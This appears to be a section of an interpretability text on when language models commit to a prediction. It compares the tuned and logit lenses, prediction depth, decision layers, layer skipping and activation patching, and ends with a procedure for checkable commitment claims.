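If some examples need more layers than others, prediction depth might measure how difficult an example is. Belrose and colleagues tested this by comparing it with the training step after which the model's answer to an example no longer changes. They used 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find that step, and applied the tuned lens and the logit lens to the finished model to find the prediction depth. These are the rank correlations for six of the eleven tasks they report:

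| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1) |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
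| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, the correlation is positive on all eleven tasks, so examples that the model learns late tend to settle at later layers. The correlation is higher than with the logit lens on eight of the tasks. With the logit lens, however, examples learned late on QQP seem to settle at earlier layers.

A biased lens could cause such a reversal. Suppose the logit lens favours "no" in most layers of a yes-or-no task. Every example whose final answer is "no" then gets a low prediction depth, and every "yes" gets a high one. If the model also settled its "no" answers late in training, the correlation would be negative regardless of how difficult the examples were. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows why a prediction depth is hard to interpret without knowing which lens produced it.

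The correlations also don't depend on the model answering correctly. Its accuracy on LogiQA is 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet the tuned-lens correlation there is close to 0.5. Both measures track how soon the model's answer, right or wrong, stops changing.

### Early guesses of common tokens

Before a prediction settles, the tuned lens often returns a very common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* studied this in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens account for more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replace about 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer's top token is rare, later layers replace it almost every time.

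The paper describes this as guessing and then refining, because early layers have little context and guess common words based on word frequencies, and later layers correct those guesses. It includes several checks that the common words don't come from the lens itself.

One check compares each token's average probability at an intermediate layer with its average in the final output. The two match closely for the tuned lens, so the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But common tokens could still be its top guess too often. If the stream contained no information and the lens returned the same word frequencies at every position, with "the" highest at 5%, the average probability of "the" would be correct even though "the" was the top guess at every position.

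The KL loss gives common tokens more influence, so the lens might learn good corrections only for them. To check this, the researchers trained a new lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss, and found that "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. This is good evidence against an effect of the training loss on that word, although the lens could still have made "the" more likely indirectly by learning to make similar words more likely.

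The paper also argues that a bias in the lens would appear at every layer, since each layer's lens has the same training objective. This argument is weak because a lens should rely more on word frequencies where the stream contains little information about the next token, so the bias would be strongest in early layers even with the same objective.

The main alternative explanation is that the guesses come from the tuned lens's constant vector, which provides nearly all of that lens's advantage in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the logit lens, which has no such vector, rare tokens dominate the early guesses. The paper attributes this to the logit lens's failure at early layers, which is plausible, but then the finding depends on one kind of lens. A direct control would be to replace each stream vector with the average over all positions. If the lens still returned "the" about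 as often, the guess would come from the lens and not from the model's processing of that text.

The evidence that early guesses get replaced is stronger than the evidence about where they come from, since the output clearly depends on context that the early readouts lack. The paper also finds that the number of layers needed varies with the type of token. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so at around layer 20. A lens that guesses "the" by default would produce part of this difference, because its guess is right from the first layer whenever the model's final prediction is "the".

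Default guesses are less likely to explain the results on facts. For correct three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token reaches the top rank at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once the model has produced "New York", it needs few layers to predict "City". Single-token answers reach the top rank at about layer 15. When the model gives a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer take more layers than single-token ones, but later tokens still tend to reach the top rank at earlier layers than the first.

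### Wrong answers and sudden decisions

If difficult questions take more layers, late commitment might help us detect wrong answers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using the tuned lens on five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and eleven multiple-choice datasets, some in more than one version. For each model and dataset, they calculated the correlation between prediction depth and whether the answer was wrong.

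The link between prediction depth and wrong answers is weak but fairly consistent. According to the paper's text, 80% of the correlations are below 0.3 and 97% are above zero, but in its table the figures are 68% (58 of 85) and 95% (81 of 85). The highest correlation is 0.484, for Mistral 7B on science questions. A correlation of 0.3 means that prediction depth accounts for 9% of the variation in whether answers are wrong, far too little to identify individual errors.

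The probability of the final choice rises abruptly, and at similar layers, for both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that uncertainty hardly affects how a model processes a question. But a wrong answer isn't necessarily an uncertain one, because a model can be confidently wrong, and on a task where it mostly guesses, its correct answers are guesses too. Such guessing would also explain why the gap in prediction depth between right and wrong answers tends to be larger on datasets where the model does better, a trend that was significant in two of the five models.

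Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, define commitment by the size of the jump. They rank the answer options at each layer with the logit lens and look for the layer at which the average rank of the eventual answer improves most. They tested four models with 100 questions from each of four datasets:

| Model | Decision layer | Average rank of the eventual answer on QASC, before and at that layer | Accuracy on QASC at that layer | Final accuracy |
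|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 2.31 → 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 2.35 → 1.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 1.86 → 1.32 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 2.41 → 1.56 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Every curve has a largest step, so its existence isn't evidence of a decision. Its size and its position across datasets are more informative. The largest step came at the same layer on all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, and on three of the four in Llama and Granite. In Qwen, an average rank of 1.04 means the eventual answer already ranks first on at least 96% of the questions. In Llama, the average of 1.42 means it doesn't yet rank first on 14% to 42% of them, since on each of those questions it is 1 to 3 places below first.

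The result also depends on how the answers are labelled. With Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 fell to 0.57, and later layers raised it to 0.77. The jump may therefore partly reflect the layer at which the model connects an answer with its label.

### Three proposed phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the network into phases instead of looking for a single layer. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each lens multiplies the stream by I + A, so A contains the correction the lens makes. They took the strongest input directions of A at every layer and used principal angles to measure how much these directions overlap between neighbouring layers.

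The overlap rises in early layers, stays fairly level and falls near the end. Lombardo and colleagues place one boundary in each half of this curve, which gives phases that cover on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth:

| Phase | Lens readouts | Changes in the stream | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The tuned lens ranks the final token first at roughly a fifth to a third of positions; the logit lens almost never does | Effective rank rises | Collecting candidates |
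| Middle | Tuned lens rises to about 56%; logit lens stays at 3% to 10% | Effective rank is stable in most models | Choosing among candidates |
| Late | Logit lens rises to 30% to 50% | Writes become up to ten times as long and, in most models, use fewer directions | Making the choice readable to the unembedding |

In deeper models, most of the extra layers fall in the middle phase, while the late phase stays almost the same length. This suggests that extra depth mainly helps a model choose between candidate tokens. The late phase is also consistent with a prediction existing before the logit lens can read it.

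The number of phases is partly an assumption of the method, because placing two boundaries always gives three parts. The boundaries moved little when the researchers varied how many directions they kept, so their positions are fairly robust. But the directions are hard to interpret, because the strongest directions of A are the ones the lens changes most, and these may not be the ones that carry the prediction. If a direction already has the form the unembedding needs, A is zero along it and the method leaves it out. The method would include an outlier dimension that the lens has to suppress, even if that dimension carried no information about the next token.

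The first layer has access to the current token, and many next tokens are easy to guess from that alone, so the early hit rate doesn't require a hidden set of candidates either. Lombardo and colleagues call their evidence for the phases' roles correlational.

The average hit rate changes smoothly across both boundaries, so neither marks a moment of commitment. Individual predictions could still change suddenly. If a different tenth of all positions switched from a wrong token to the right one at each of ten successive layers, the average would rise in a straight line.

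The method would also be difficult to apply to GPT-2 small, because twelve layers give only eleven comparisons between neighbouring layers, and the researchers smooth the curve over several layers before looking for boundaries.

### Skipping and swapping later layers

If a model has committed at some layer, the later layers should be unnecessary. The logit lens tests a version of this, since it skips all later blocks. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal therefore suggest that a model answering multiple-choice questions could run without the layers after its decision layer. Their figures support this for Qwen when the answer labels are letters or ordinary numerals, but in Llama, removing the last 14 layers would reduce accuracy on QASC from 0.74 to 0.59.

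Skipping one layer at a time is a much weaker test. In the 12-layer example, the logit of "cat" is 0.12 above that of "dog" after layer 9. Blocks 10, 11 and 12 change this lead by −0.14, +0.21 and +0.13, for a final lead of 0.32. If each block writes the same vector regardless of its input, skipping only block 10, 11 or 12 leaves "cat" ahead by 0.46, 0.11 or 0.19 respectively, but skipping both 11 and 12 makes the model predict "dog". From single skips alone, one would conclude that the model had committed by layer 9, although the later blocks together decide the outcome.

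Such redundancy may be common, since deleting almost any single layer of Pythia 6.9B has little effect on perplexity. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, even late layers affect the current prediction.

Swapping layers tests whether their order matters. If we exchange blocks 10 and 11 in the example, the lead of "cat" after the last three blocks is 0.33, 0.19 and 0.32. The output is unchanged, but "cat" now stays on top from layer 7 onwards, so the prediction depth falls from 11 to 7. Prediction depth can therefore depend on the order in which blocks add their contributions, even when that order doesn't affect the output. In a real model, each swapped block would also receive a different input, which could itself change the output.

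### Replacing the stream with that of another prompt

Patching replaces the residual stream vector at one layer and position with the vector from another prompt, then runs the remaining layers. If the model then gives the other prompt's answer, the copied vector contained enough information to determine it. If the model keeps its original answer, later layers could still get that answer from the rest of the text.

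*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used patching to test an apparent two-step pattern in how models answer multiple-choice questions. The tuned lens shows the valid options moving to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model choosing between them later. The researchers copied the residual stream at the answer position of a sentiment question (with the options "positive" and "negative") into a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the stream at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one.

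This shows, without relying on a lens, when the type of answer is fixed at the answer position. It doesn't show when the model chooses between A and B. Showing that would require copying between two questions with different correct letters. The tuned lens predicted the layer of the change well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, it placed the change too late because lower-case letters and words such as "neutral" occupied some of the top ranks.

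MicroLens provides a finer comparison in Gemma 3 4B. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the copied vectors come from the same question about Oakland. "Readable" here means that a word is among the Jacobian lens's top five, and the layers for readability are medians over 25 such questions:

| Event | Layer (of 34) |
|---|---|
| The state is readable at the city's name | 7 |
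| The state is readable at the last token | 23 |
| Copying the stream at the city's name no longer changes the answer | 25 |
| Copying the stream at the last token begins to change the answer | 25 |
| The capital is readable at the last token | 27 |

From layer 25, the last token's stream determines the answer, but the capital typically becomes readable only two layers later. The toy model that stored "dog" in a coordinate the unembedding ignores shows how this can happen. Copying its stream after the second block would also copy the answer, even though the logit lens still returned "cat" at that point. In Gemma the gap is small, only one layer on the Dallas question, so a different lens or a looser threshold could remove it.

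*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar order in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which also handles sound and images. Adding a vector to make the output express an emotion worked best at layer 19, and the accuracy of trained classifiers levelled off at layer 20. The word for the emotion entered the logit lens's top 50 only at layer 23.

A lens can also show the final token before the model commits to it. In the sentiment task, the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B favours "positive" on average until the last layer. The correct answer for a positive review therefore appears early, but the lens often shows the same word for negative reviews. A match with the final token is informative only if the readout would have been different for a different answer.

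A word can also be readable at a token but have little influence there. "Texas" is readable at Gemma's last token at layer 23, but when it was swapped for "California" there, along the Jacobian lens's directions, the model output the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs. The same swap at the city's name succeeded in 92% of pairs. MicroLens concludes that the model uses the state only at the city's name. The failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one, because the last token might also hold the state in a form that these directions don't capture.

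Answers can be readable before a model starts writing its reasoning. MicroLens asked Gemma 400 questions with an instruction to think step by step and examined the 258 it answered correctly. The Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt for 92% of simple factual questions, 43% of two-step questions and 5% of puzzles about ordering objects. A plausible wrong answer ranked first for at most 5% of the questions in the first two groups. But MicroLens didn't edit these early answers, so we don't know whether the written reasoning or the final answer depends on them.

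### Making a commitment claim that others can check

For a model such as GPT-2 small, the following procedure takes little computing time.

1. Choose the lens and the measure before looking at the results, and state whether the ranking covers the whole vocabulary or only the answer options. It is best to report the first match and the prediction depth together, since a large gap between them is a sign of guesses or near ties.
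2. Run the same lens on the average stream vector of each layer. If it returns the supposed answer without any information about the text, an early match at that layer doesn't count.
3. Build pairs of prompts that have the same length and differ in one word, but have different answers. For each pair, copy the last token's stream from one prompt to the other at every layer, and record how often the answer changes to match. With 100 pairs, GPT-2 small needs 1,200 runs in each direction.
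4. Repeat the copying at the position of the word that differs. The layer at which this stops working shows when later positions no longer need that word.
5. Remove all blocks after the proposed commitment layer, and separately skip each of them. Report how often the top token changes in both cases.
6. Give the spread over prompts for every measure. An average commitment layer of 8 could describe a model that always settles at layer 8, or one that settles at layer 4 on half of the prompts and at layer 12 on the rest.

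A claim might then read: "On 100 pairs of country–capital prompts, copying the last token's stream changes the answer in at least 90% of cases from layer 9 onward, and the logit lens's top token stops changing at a median of layer 10." Another researcher can repeat both measurements and may find either one wrong.
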